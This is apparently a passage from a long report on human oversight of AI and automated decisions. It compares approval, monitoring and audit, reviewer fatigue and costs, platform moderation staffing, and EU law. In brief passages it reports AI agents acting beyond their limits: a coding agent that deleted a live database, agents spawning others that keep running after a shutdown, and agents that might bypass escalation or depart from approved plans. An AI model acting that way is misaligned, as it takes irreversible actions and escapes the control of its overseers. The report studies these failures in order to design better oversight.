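| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

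Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequences may have helped further, but the plausible effect ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The better screens took at least twice as long to read as the short description, and participants found them more demanding. Each participant made only 12 decisions, so the study cannot show whether people would still read the screens on the hundredth request.

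*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of whole plans as one way agent systems try to reduce fatigue. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that users engage with plans, but it does not measure how many errors they catch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. If the agent departs from the plan, it takes actions the reviewer did not approve.

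Planted test cases measurably affect attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays with known outcomes and told people afterwards whether they had been right. People then found more of the real targets and made hardly any more false reports. The extra displays worked about equally well when they came together and when they were scattered through the session with a target in every one.

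In further experiments, people who often saw a planted T got better at finding real Ts but not much better at finding another letter. The benefit of planted cases seems to come from making targets feel common rather than from the feedback. In the scattered version, planted cases raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%.

A payments reviewer who checks 160 random payments a day would need about 16 planted errors to bring the share of errors up to 10%, which adds 48 minutes of work. If all 16 were duplicate payments, the reviewer might still overlook wrong amounts. Airports use a version of this method, projecting images of weapons into scans of real luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. None of these studies tested the method on people who approve an AI system's actions.

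Becker and colleagues also list measures that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect in earlier research. Showing people which parts of the display they had not looked at made no difference. Filming them improved detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. A forced delay before answering did not eliminate the effect, so a payments screen that greyed out the "approve" button for ten seconds might only lengthen the queue. Having two people search produced mixed results.

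Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. Breaks reduced the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments, but that was a different task, and the benefit for approvals depends on how well a fresh reviewer performs. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment had handed over to a colleague before reaching 50 prompts, and the decline was entirely due to repetition, their catch rate would still have been only about 17%. Rotation helps more in an office whose reviewers start the day with a catch rate of 80%.

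The same paper proposes that people state their reasons before they consent. Reviewers might have to say what evidence would change their minds, or record a decision before seeing the system's answer. Hospitals have tried requiring a written justification for overriding serious warnings, but only single-site studies have shown that this is feasible. Reviewers who must fill in a text box 160 times a day may start typing "looks fine" out of habit. The office should test any such measure with planted errors before adopting it, and again some months later, when the novelty has worn off.

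## What each form of oversight costs in labour and losses

Breaks, planted errors and written reasons all take up reviewers' time, so an office has to compare their cost with the losses they prevent. The same comparison applies to oversight as a whole. In the payments office, a day costs

*w* × *H* + *d* × *D* + *L* × *E*

Here *w* is the hourly wage ($40) and *H* is the number of hours the office pays reviewers for, including time spent waiting for cases. *D* is the number of correct payments that wait for a reviewer, and *d* is what each delay costs the supplier. *L* is the loss from a wrong payment ($500), and *E* is the number of wrong payments that the office neither stops nor recovers.

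The table below leaves out idle time and delay. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, except in the third row.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Cost of reviews | Wrong payments that stand | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0 | $0 | 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Approval of every payment | 10,000 | $20,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Approval of every payment, 13.6% catch rate | 10,000 | $20,000 | 86.4 | $43,200 | $63,200 |
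| Approval of flagged payments | 585 | $1,170 | 28 | $14,000 | $15,170 |
| Monitoring of flagged payments, four reviewers | 585 | $1,170 | 31.4 | $15,700 | $16,870 |
| Random audit of 300 payments, with refunds | 300 | $600 | 97.6 | $48,800 | $49,400 |

Having a person approve only the flagged payments is the cheapest option. Compared with having a person approve every payment, it saves almost $19,000 in wages but lets through eight more errors, which cost $4,000 in total.

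Monitoring the same payments costs about $1,700 more, because each day reviewers reach three or four errors after the 25-minute deadline. In return, no supplier waits for money. If reviewers could use the full 30-minute recall window, the total would be about $16,100. These figures assume that every reversal made in time succeeds. If only half succeeded, monitoring would cost about $34,000, more than approving everything.

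The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's test of people shown a dangerous command, so it isn't an estimate for payments. It is used here to show what happens if reviewers are much worse than the office expects. Approving everything would then cost $20,000 in wages and prevent only $6,800 in losses, so the office would do better with no reviewers. Approving only the flagged payments would still be worthwhile, with wages and remaining losses totalling about $45,000.

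On an ordinary day, the audit barely pays for itself. Auditors find 2.4 errors on average, and if suppliers refund none of them, the day costs $50,600. The audit is worth much more when the error rate rises. If the rate jumped to 3% and, without audits, nobody noticed for ten working days, the extra 200 wrong payments a day would cost $1 million. With the alarm set at seven errors, auditors would catch the rise in 1.7 days on average, which would limit the extra loss to about $170,000. Even without refunds, daily audits would pay for themselves if this happened once in five years.

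An office with a screen might notice such a rise anyway, because flagged cases would increase from 585 to about 755 a day, more than four reviewers could handle. But if the screen didn't flag the new errors, the queue would stay the same length and only the audit would find them.

### Idle time and delay

The office pays its reviewers for whole shifts. Four reviewers cost $1,280 a day, including $110 for idle time, and five cost $1,600, including $430 for idle time. The fifth reviewer is worth the extra $320 under monitoring, because almost no case then misses the deadline and the office saves about $1,700. Under approval, a fifth reviewer only shortens the wait from seven minutes to one.

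With idle time included, approval with four reviewers costs $15,280 and monitoring with five costs $15,600. Approval also holds up 495 correct payments a day, so monitoring is cheaper overall if each delay costs the supplier more than about 65 cents. A ten-minute delay costs less than that for most invoices, but it could cost far more at a shop till. An office that ignored costs to other people would set *d* at zero and choose approval in both cases.

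Large teams need proportionally less idle time to keep waits short. By the Erlang C formula, 66 reviewers could approve every payment with an average wait of about half a minute while idle about 5% of the time. Five reviewers handling flagged payments are idle 27% of the time, and those payments still wait longer on average.

### Where the ranking changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time, again counting only review time and losses.

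| Assumption | Value in the example | Approving everything is cheapest | Approving everything costs more than no oversight | Approving flagged payments costs more than no oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per wrong payment | $500 | Above about $2,350 | Below $250 | Below about $16 |
| Catch rate | 80% | Never | Below 40% | Below 2.6% |
| Time per review | 3 minutes | Below about 38 seconds | Above 6 minutes | Above about 92 minutes |

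Approving flagged payments beats no oversight under almost any plausible assumption. The case for approving everything depends much more on the assumptions. The programmers who fixed 39% of hidden errors fall just below the 40% threshold, and they spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the error, well above the six-minute threshold. The assumptions also affect one another, since reviewers rushed to finish in 38 seconds would be unlikely to keep catching 80% of errors.

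The ten wrong payments that the screen passes each day matter more when errors are expensive. At $5,000 per wrong payment, approving everything would cost $120,000 and approving only flagged payments about $141,000. The office could also use a looser screen that flags 95% of wrong payments and 20% of correct ones. That screen wasted money at $500 per error, but at $2,500 per error it would cost about $64,000, less than either approving everything or keeping the stricter screen.

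Approving only flagged payments saves the most when reviews are neither very cheap nor very expensive. Compared with the cheaper of no oversight and approving every payment, it saves nothing when a review takes 38 seconds, 49% at three minutes and 67% at six, but the saving then shrinks to zero at 92 minutes. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds a similar pattern for SCALE, a policy that combines AI scores with human checks of selected cases. SCALE presumably saves less at the extremes because cheap reviewers can check everything and expensive ones are hardly worth using.

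SCALE's saving over using only people also grew as the error target became stricter. When the permitted error rate fell from 5% to 0.01%, the saving rose from 35% to 39%, even though SCALE's cost rose from 714 to 2,081 units. SCALE selects a larger pool of cases when the target is stricter, whereas the payments office keeps the same screen unless somebody adjusts it.

### What simpler cost models leave out

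Some cost models assume that human reviewers catch every error. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an escalated decision costs only the reviewer's labour, so an AI system should act alone only if its chance of being wrong is below the labour cost divided by the cost of an error. With a $2 review and a $500 loss, the system would escalate any payment with more than a 0.4% chance of being wrong. The office's threshold is higher, at 0.5%, because its reviewers miss a fifth of the errors.

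This assumption has a larger effect on the total. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds a penalty for errors in decisions that the system makes alone, but none for errors that a reviewer approves. Under that method, the cost of approving flagged payments at the payments office would cover ten errors instead of 28 and fall from $15,170 to $6,170.

Turan includes errors caused by reviewer fatigue in the cost of an escalation policy. If fatigue steadily lowered the catch rate from 80% to 40% over the day, approving flagged payments would cost about $24,200.

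*The Stochastic Gap* usefully calculates the cost of a whole case when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Suppose each payment involved five decisions and the screen flagged 5.85% of those decisions. The office would need 2,925 reviews a day, costing $5,850. If flags were independent, about one payment in four would need at least one review by a person.

### What companies say oversight costs

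Human oversight can be the largest running cost of an AI agent. For customer service in banking, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) attributes 70% to 75% of an agent's variable running costs to oversight and often only 20% to 25% to tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. These are McKinsey's own figures, and the consultancy doesn't name the banks or explain its calculation. The figures exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

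Reviews' share of the combined cost of software and reviews depends heavily on the price of the software. *Unlocking agentic value*, by the consultancy EY, describes a customer service chat that once cost 4 cents and might now cost $1.20, because the agent looks things up, plans and calls on other agents. If the software in the payments office cost 4 cents per decision, reviews of flagged payments would make up 75% of the combined cost, close to McKinsey's figure. At $1.20 per decision, the same reviews would make up 9%.

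A high share is therefore a poor reason to cut oversight. The share also leaves out losses from errors, which in the payments office are 12 times the cost of reviewing flagged payments. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. In its illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, yet the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

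A better way of choosing which decisions humans review can reduce both review costs and losses. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tested a model that estimates when an AI moderator's judgement is unreliable. Compared with a standard method, it reduced escalations from 315 to 227 and the expected cost of reviews and errors from $122 to $77 on a text-only dataset from OpenAI, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the moderator. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, escalations fell from 248 to 162 and the cost from $74 to $41. These costs were calculated on a test set, and the saving was not large for every model.

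### Staffing and volume on social media

Reports required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are a rare public source of figures on how many people check automated decisions. Very large online platforms must publish data on content moderation twice a year (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026), but the DSA does not set a minimum number of moderators (Virkkunen, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, 2025).

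According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, and software made 19.3 million (81%) of those removals. Meta checks such decisions afterwards by auditing random samples and handling complaints. Users filed 2.25 million complaints about removals of this kind, and Meta restored 786,034 items.

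If each review took three minutes, as in the payments office, reviewing every complaint would take about 113,000 hours, and approving every automated removal beforehand would take 967,000. Relying on complaints takes much less labour, but people who don't complain get no review unless an audit happens to include their post. Meta's report gives no review times, so the real hours could be very different.

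Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for the EU's official languages, shared between Facebook and Instagram. About two thirds worked in Spanish or Portuguese, which Meta's teams cover globally. Another 4,600 people worldwide handled material that needs no language skills, such as nudity. Dividing removals by reviewers would therefore give a misleading estimate of workload, and would also ignore the posts that reviewers examined and left up.

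The number of moderators has since fallen. Social Media Today (2026), a trade publication, reports that Meta's EU total dropped from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its latest report. TikTok had 6,354 EU moderators in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026 (Social Media Today, 2026). Over those six months TikTok removed around 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review.

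These cuts presumably save wages, but the staffing figures cannot show whether more harmful posts now stay up. To find out, a platform has to examine posts that nobody flagged. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has started using AI to help measure how common violating content is. That could make audits cheaper, provided people still check enough of the AI's judgements to know how often it is wrong.

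Comparisons between platforms are also difficult. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026), a Danish government study of eight platforms, found that monthly moderation actions ranged from about 10,000 per million users on YouTube to 355,000 on Pinterest. The platforms moderate different material in different ways, and the study reports unclear categories and missing explanations.

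### Experts, training and skill

Hourly wages don't reflect everything an office loses by assigning hard-to-replace people to oversight. If checking payments required specialists at $200 an hour, approving every payment would cost $110,000 a day, and approving only flagged payments would cost about $19,900. The specialists would also have less time for their other work, and the office might not find enough of them at any wage.

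In the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram had 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators between them but only one who spoke Maltese, the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found. One person cannot cover nights, holidays and illness. But languages with few reviewers do not always have high reversal rates. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, Meta reversed 24.7% of automated decisions on Maltese content, 23.1% on Italian content, for which it had 343 reviewers, and 6.4% on Estonian content, for which it had three. Meta warns that some reversals do not correct errors and that some errors never lead to a reversal.

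Training adds to the cost of every reviewer. Meta gives several weeks of training to people who review allegedly illegal content, and its contracts with outside firms require psychological support. In the payments office, four weeks of paid training would cost $6,400 per person. Spread over a year of 250 working days, that adds about $26 a day, or 8% of the reviewer's wages. If reviewers left after six months, it would add 16%.

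Loss of skill costs money by lowering the catch rate. For flagged payments, each percentage point of the catch rate is worth $450 a day. Having staff process 100 payments by hand costs $200, so it would pay for itself if it kept the catch rate half a point higher than it would otherwise be.

### Wrongly refused decisions

Reviewers also refuse some correct payments. Suppose they refuse 5% of them, and each wrong refusal costs $50 in phone calls, extra work and late fees. Requiring approval for every payment would then produce 495 wrong refusals a day and add $24,750, bringing the total to $54,750, which is more than having no oversight would cost. Requiring approval only for flagged payments would produce about 25 wrong refusals and add $1,240.

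Even a low error rate produces many wrong removals on a large platform. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2% and 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. If that rate applies to removals, about 220,000 were mistakes. For the second half of 2025, Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were confirmed as correct, although the two rates may measure different things. If the 97.6% rate also applied to automated removals in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of them would be mistakes.

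The people affected bear most of these losses. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored 861,537 closed accounts in the EU after complaints. The owners could not use any Facebook service until their accounts were restored. A platform that counted only its own wages and losses would leave out this loss of access.

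## Which form of oversight suits which decisions

The payments office handles ordinary invoices best by having a person approve the flagged ones. Approval would fail for a driverless car, which can't wait seven minutes for a reviewer. It would also fail for a loan system that discriminates, because each unfair refusal can look fair on its own. An office therefore has to choose a form of oversight that suits the decision.

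### What to find out about a decision

A decision deserves more checking when a mistake would do more harm. An office that counts only its own losses will check too little, so it should also count harm to other people, such as a family that loses a house because a bank wrongly refused them a loan.

The next two properties are the recall window and how long the decision can wait before the delay does harm. An invoice due at the end of the month can wait for days, but the office can recall the payment only within 30 minutes of sending it. A bank has to block a suspicious card payment at once, but it can lift the block as soon as the customer calls.

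| | Can wait for a reviewer | Cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Any of the three, depending on cost | Monitoring or audit |
| Irreversible | Approval | No reviewer can act in time |

An office with more decisions than its reviewers can approve has to use a screen to select which ones they see. Any error the screen misses in an irreversible decision is permanent.

To stop an error, a reviewer must also be able to see it in the individual case. Anyone with the payment history can see the second payment for the office chairs, but some errors appear only when somebody compares many cases. In 2020 Ofqual, a British exams regulator, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades according to their schools' past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most, according to the EDPS. A reviewer checking one lowered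 grade would probably have found it plausible.

Audit suits decisions where errors come in patterns, because an auditor who finds one case in the sample can trace all the others from it. Approval or monitoring is better suited to decisions where errors are isolated, since finding one does not help an auditor find the next.

The last property is whether the affected person can object. Objections can replace some review, but only if people know about the decision, have a reason to complain and can reach somebody who can change it. A supplier who is paid twice, for example, has no reason to complain.

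### A procedure for choosing

An office can work through these properties in six steps:

1. Check the law. If it requires a person to confirm the decision beforehand, use approval. The remaining steps then show what to add.
2. Plant errors and measure whether reviewers recognise them with the evidence they would have at work. If they don't, and better evidence doesn't help, checking single cases will achieve little. Use audit if the office can repair the harm later. If the harm is serious and permanent, don't automate unless tests show that the system makes fewer such errors than the people it would replace.
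3. Find out whether the office can undo a wrong decision. If it can do so cheaply even weeks later, audit is enough. If it has less time but reviewers can reach almost all flagged cases before the recall window closes, use monitoring, or approval if the decision can wait and approval costs less. If they can't, treat the decision as irreversible.
4. If the decision is irreversible but can wait, use approval. When there are too many decisions to approve, use a screen only if the office can bear the errors it will pass.
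5. If the decision is irreversible and can't wait, no reviewer can help with it. Let the system act only where tests show that it does better than a person, and only if it has a safe way to stop. Otherwise, don't automate.
6. Add a random audit to whatever the earlier steps have produced.

The test of whether reviewers can see an error comes before the question of how serious the harm would be. If they can't see the error, requiring their approval for a serious decision adds a sign-off without reducing the harm.

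### Eight decisions

| Decision | Reversible? | Can it wait? | Is the error visible in one case? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment abroad | Rarely | Hours or days | Yes, with the right records | Approval by two people |
| Loan refusal | Partly | Days | Wrong facts are, bias is not | Approval, appeals and audit |
| Fraud block on a card | Yes | No | Yes, to the cardholder | Monitoring and audit |
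| Removal of a post | Yes, but its readers may have moved on | Sometimes | Usually, with enough context | Monitoring or approval, and audit |
| Medical image | Often not, if a disease goes untreated | Days in screening, minutes in an emergency | Sometimes | Approval and audit |
| Agent's code edit | Yes, before release | Yes | Often only in a test | Approval of the finished change |
| Change to a live system | Only with a tested way back | Usually | Partly | Approval, then monitoring |
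| Driverless car's manoeuvre | No | No | Not in time | None of the three in time; audit afterwards |

When a large payment needs approval from two people, the second should check something different from the first. Two people who read the same forged invoice will probably make the same mistake, so one of them could instead call the supplier on a number from the office's own records.

A card block is unusual because the system's decision is to stop something. If a bank made each block wait for approval, a thief could keep spending in the meantime. But if the bank's screen had the same error rates as the payments office's, about 85% of its blocks would stop genuine purchases. The bank can block first and then message the cardholder, who usually knows at once whether the purchase is genuine. That makes the cardholder a better judge than anyone at the bank, except when a fraudster has tricked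 them into paying. Bank staff can then concentrate on cardholders who don't answer or whose answers look suspicious.

Content moderation can also do harm both by removing a post and by leaving it up. A platform can restore a post about a demonstration, but nobody needs it once the demonstration is over. A threat that stays up for a few hours may do permanent harm. It therefore makes sense to remove apparent threats at once and have people check those removals quickly, while borderline political posts stay up until a person approves their removal. Both arrangements depend on giving reviewers enough time. The EDPS describes moderators who have to judge flagged material within seconds, which is hardly enough time to tell whether a post is a threat or quotes one.

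It helps to split decisions about medical images into triage and diagnosis. If a system spots a possible stroke, it can move the scan to the top of the radiologist's list on its own while staff monitor the list, because the move is urgent and easy to reverse. The diagnosis has permanent consequences, so it should remain with a doctor who has the time and knowledge to disagree with the system. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, on the assumption that oncologists would catch its mistakes. According to the EDPS, many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or a good enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

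An agent's code edit and a change to a live system may contain the same text, but they differ in how far the effects spread and whether anyone can reverse them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the ways an agent can act on a computer. A single click looks minor but may confirm a deletion. A typed command usually leaves a clearer record, but it can affect far more files at once. An office should therefore choose the form of oversight by an action's effect, not by how technical it looks.

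Before release, a programmer can approve the finished change after running tests that would expose an error. A live change needs both approval and a rehearsed way to reverse it. The payments office could first apply a change to 1% of its payments and watch them for an hour. Even if the change made all of those payments wrong, only 12 or 13 would go out. Some live changes cannot be reversed, however closely people watch them. Deleted data cannot be restored without a backup, for example, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database.

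None of the three models fits the driverless car's manoeuvre, because the car has usually hit someone by the time a person understands that it is about to. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The EDPS recounts that the safety driver, who was on board to monitor the car, was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators also faulted Uber's design for not ensuring that she paid attention. An alert driver might have prevented this crash, but the job involved hours of inactivity and left only a few seconds to react.

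People can still oversee the system as a whole. They decide beforehand on which roads and in what weather the car may drive, and what it does when it is unsure, such as pulling over. Afterwards, engineers can audit its journeys and correct faults that would otherwise recur. But nobody oversees the individual manoeuvres, and the case for allowing this rests on evidence that the car has fewer serious accidents than human drivers on the same roads.

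### What European law fixes in advance

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess credit. *Article 14* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

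Article 14 therefore doesn't require approval in general. Monitoring can satisfy it if reviewers can intervene in time. Audit alone probably can't, because it doesn't let anyone intervene while the system is running.

An organisation may also have to show afterwards that a reviewer could have intervened. Royce Priem, a contributor to the European Commission forum thread *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, argues that software must record at the time whether a decision can still be reversed, because nobody can reconstruct this later. His comment has no legal authority, but it is sound advice for anyone who relies on monitoring.

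The Act does require approval for one use, remote biometric identification. This means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The two may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The Act's explanation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person.

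The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, someone can lose their freedom because of a wrong match.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review places credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second.

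Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that starts using a credit system in early 2027 might therefore never have to comply with Article 14 for that system.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already bars organisations from basing a decision solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

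Much then depends on the word "solely". The main ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to pay what they owe. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the court relied on a German court's account, in which an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

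Lenders can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk confirm whatever the score implies. But a high agreement rate is hard to interpret, because even a conscientious reviewer agrees with a good system almost all the time. The court was concerned with how much the score influences the lender, not how accurate it is, so even a lender with excellent scores could fall under Article 22. To show that its staff make the decisions, a lender would need records of what they examined and which refusals they changed.

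The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to employment in April 2023, when it ruled in favour of Uber drivers, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports. Uber argued that people had reviewed its software's decisions. The court found these reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", so it treated the decisions as solely automated, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

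The EDPS goes further in its practical advice, which it does not present as legal interpretation. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the system makes the decisions itself and to oversee it accordingly.

In Singapore, the IMDA's guidance on approval for agents' high-stakes and irreversible actions agrees with the fourth step of the procedure above.

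### Must a person approve every serious decision about a person?

Some people would want a bank employee to approve each loan refusal even if this stopped only a few wrong ones. The applicant may have a good explanation that isn't in the data, such as a year of low income because of an illness. Somebody should also be able to answer for the refusal. And if the bank checks refusals only when people complain, it relies on applicants to challenge the wrong ones, and they may not know that they have grounds to object.

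The opposing argument is that people asked to approve decisions mostly sign off without reviewing them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent debt notices when the figures differed. The EDPS writes that employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management had set volume targets. Green's objection that a human signature can make a flawed system look acceptable applies here. Staff could instead use the time they spend signing to handle appeals.

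The number of people who appeal is therefore an important part of the dispute. Imagine a bank that refuses 1,000 loans a day, 50 of them wrongly. If reviewers must approve each refusal and spend three minutes on it, they need 50 hours. If they catch 40% of the errors, they correct 20. In the same 50 hours, they could hear 150 appeals of 20 minutes each. Suppose they recognise 90% of the errors in an appeal, because the applicant explains what is wrong. Appeals then correct more errors than approval only if more than 44% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal. If 5% appeal, the figure Cigna expected, appeals correct about two errors a day.

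These figures are invented, but they show why a right of appeal is a poor substitute for review when few people use it. Approval by a clerk who sees only the system's own file wouldn't solve the problem, since that clerk can't learn about the applicant's illness either. The best use of the reviewers' time is probably to invite every refused applicant to add information before the refusal becomes final, and have a person decide the cases of those who do.

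Approving decisions one at a time is the wrong way to catch discrimination. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a biased system as readily as a fair one. To detect discrimination, a bank has to compare refusals across groups of applicants, which requires an audit.

People who think every applicant deserves human judgement, whatever its effect on accuracy, will not accept this arithmetic. But their position still requires a reviewer to consider the case, so a law that requires only a signature provides neither accuracy nor respect for the applicant.

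### Combining the models and changing between them

The models work well together because each covers decisions the others miss. The payments office could approve large payments and first payments to new suppliers, monitor the other payments that its screen flags, and audit a random sample of those the screen passes.

Auditing a sample of the payments that the screen passes can reveal faults that approval and monitoring of flagged payments would miss. The screen passes 9,415 payments a day, which normally contain ten errors. Auditors who check 300 of these payments and recognise 80% of the errors in them will find about one error every four days. Suppose a new fault adds 100 errors a day that the screen can't detect. If the office raises an alarm whenever auditors find at least two errors in a day, it has a 77% chance of noticing the fault on the first day and a 2.7% chance of a false alarm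 on an ordinary day. The audit costs 600 dollars a day.

Organisations seem to have kept their AI agents under close control so far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. As a system proves reliable, its owners will want to loosen approval requirements. The table lists evidence that should count for and against doing so.

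| Evidence | Supports a move to monitoring | Supports a return to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | The error rate stays below a limit set in advance | The audit alarm goes off |
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch as many in time as they did under approval | They catch fewer |
| Trial reversals | They succeed within the recall window | They fail or take too long |
| The queue | Almost all flagged cases reach a reviewer in time | More of them miss the deadline |
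| The system and its work | Nothing important has changed during the trial | The model, its tools or the mix of cases changes |

The last row follows *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which recommends repeating the evaluation whenever such a change occurs.

A long run of approvals doesn't show that an AI's decisions are sound, because a reviewer who reads nothing produces the same record. A payments office has to use audited decisions instead. If it will accept at most one unrecoverable payment error in 1,000, it needs 3,000 randomly chosen payments with no such error, by the rule of three (at 95% confidence). If its auditors catch only 80% of errors, it needs 3,750, which takes 13 working days at 300 a day.

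A system's accuracy alone does not determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the second at 29.6%. The second probably needed less review because it gave better signals of when it was wrong.

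The office should be able to return to approval faster than it moved away from it, because a fault would continue while the office waited for 3,750 cases. Returning is also difficult, because if a fault forces the office to approve every payment again, five reviewers can complete only 800 of the day's 10,000. The office therefore has to decide in advance which payments will stop and who will process the urgent ones by hand.

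Published research is of limited help in making this choice. Dhanorkar and colleagues find that most work on human oversight is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. An office could learn more by randomly assigning similar low-value payments to approval, monitoring or audit, planting the same errors in each group, and comparing the losses.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* raises the possibility of judging an agent like an apprentice, who earns trust through a record of good work. Unlike an apprentice, an AI system can't be held answerable for a mistake, so a named person has to answer for each decision to loosen control.

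### When agents produce more work than people can check

Systems in which several agents pass work to each other are harder to fit into any of these arrangements. The same framework, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, calls the main problem "oversight saturation", meaning that agents act faster and on a larger scale than human overseers can follow. More agents produce more activity to oversee. Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill can then set in long before a visible failure.

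Handovers between agents can also hide errors. In one of the framework's invented examples, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A person approving the booking would see a valid flight to the right conference. A form with required fields would help more here than another reviewer, because the booking agent would have to stop and request the missing details.

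Besides limits on each reviewer's workload, the framework recommends several controls:

- Let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, so that people see the serious ones.
- Give reviewers software for searching and summarising the agents' records.
- Give them the power to stop agents, withdraw their access and reverse their actions.
- Have reviewers judge past cases with plenty of time, then compare the results with what they catch under a normal workload.
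- Reserve some decisions for people to make themselves, so that they keep their skills.

Comparing unhurried review with ordinary review is especially useful because it measures saturation directly. If reviewers in the payments office recognised 80% of errors with ample time and 50% on a normal afternoon, workload would account for most of the difference.

Stopping a group of agents is more complicated than stopping one, because an agent may have started others that can continue after somebody shuts it down. The framework recommends that a shutdown reach all of them and that every agent have a time limit in case the shutdown misses some.

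Using AI models to check other models would reduce the reviewers' workload, but the checkers may make the same mistakes. The framework cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An office that uses AI to screen decisions should therefore choose a different model from the one that makes them, and still have people audit a random sample.

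*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) builds on the framework with a design in which separate software decides what to escalate, so an agent can't suppress or bypass a request. The design also sets a permitted rate of escalation. If requests exceed that rate, the software either reduces what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Reducing the agent's powers is the better response because it cuts the number of requests, whereas a second approver doubles the work when reviewers are already behind.
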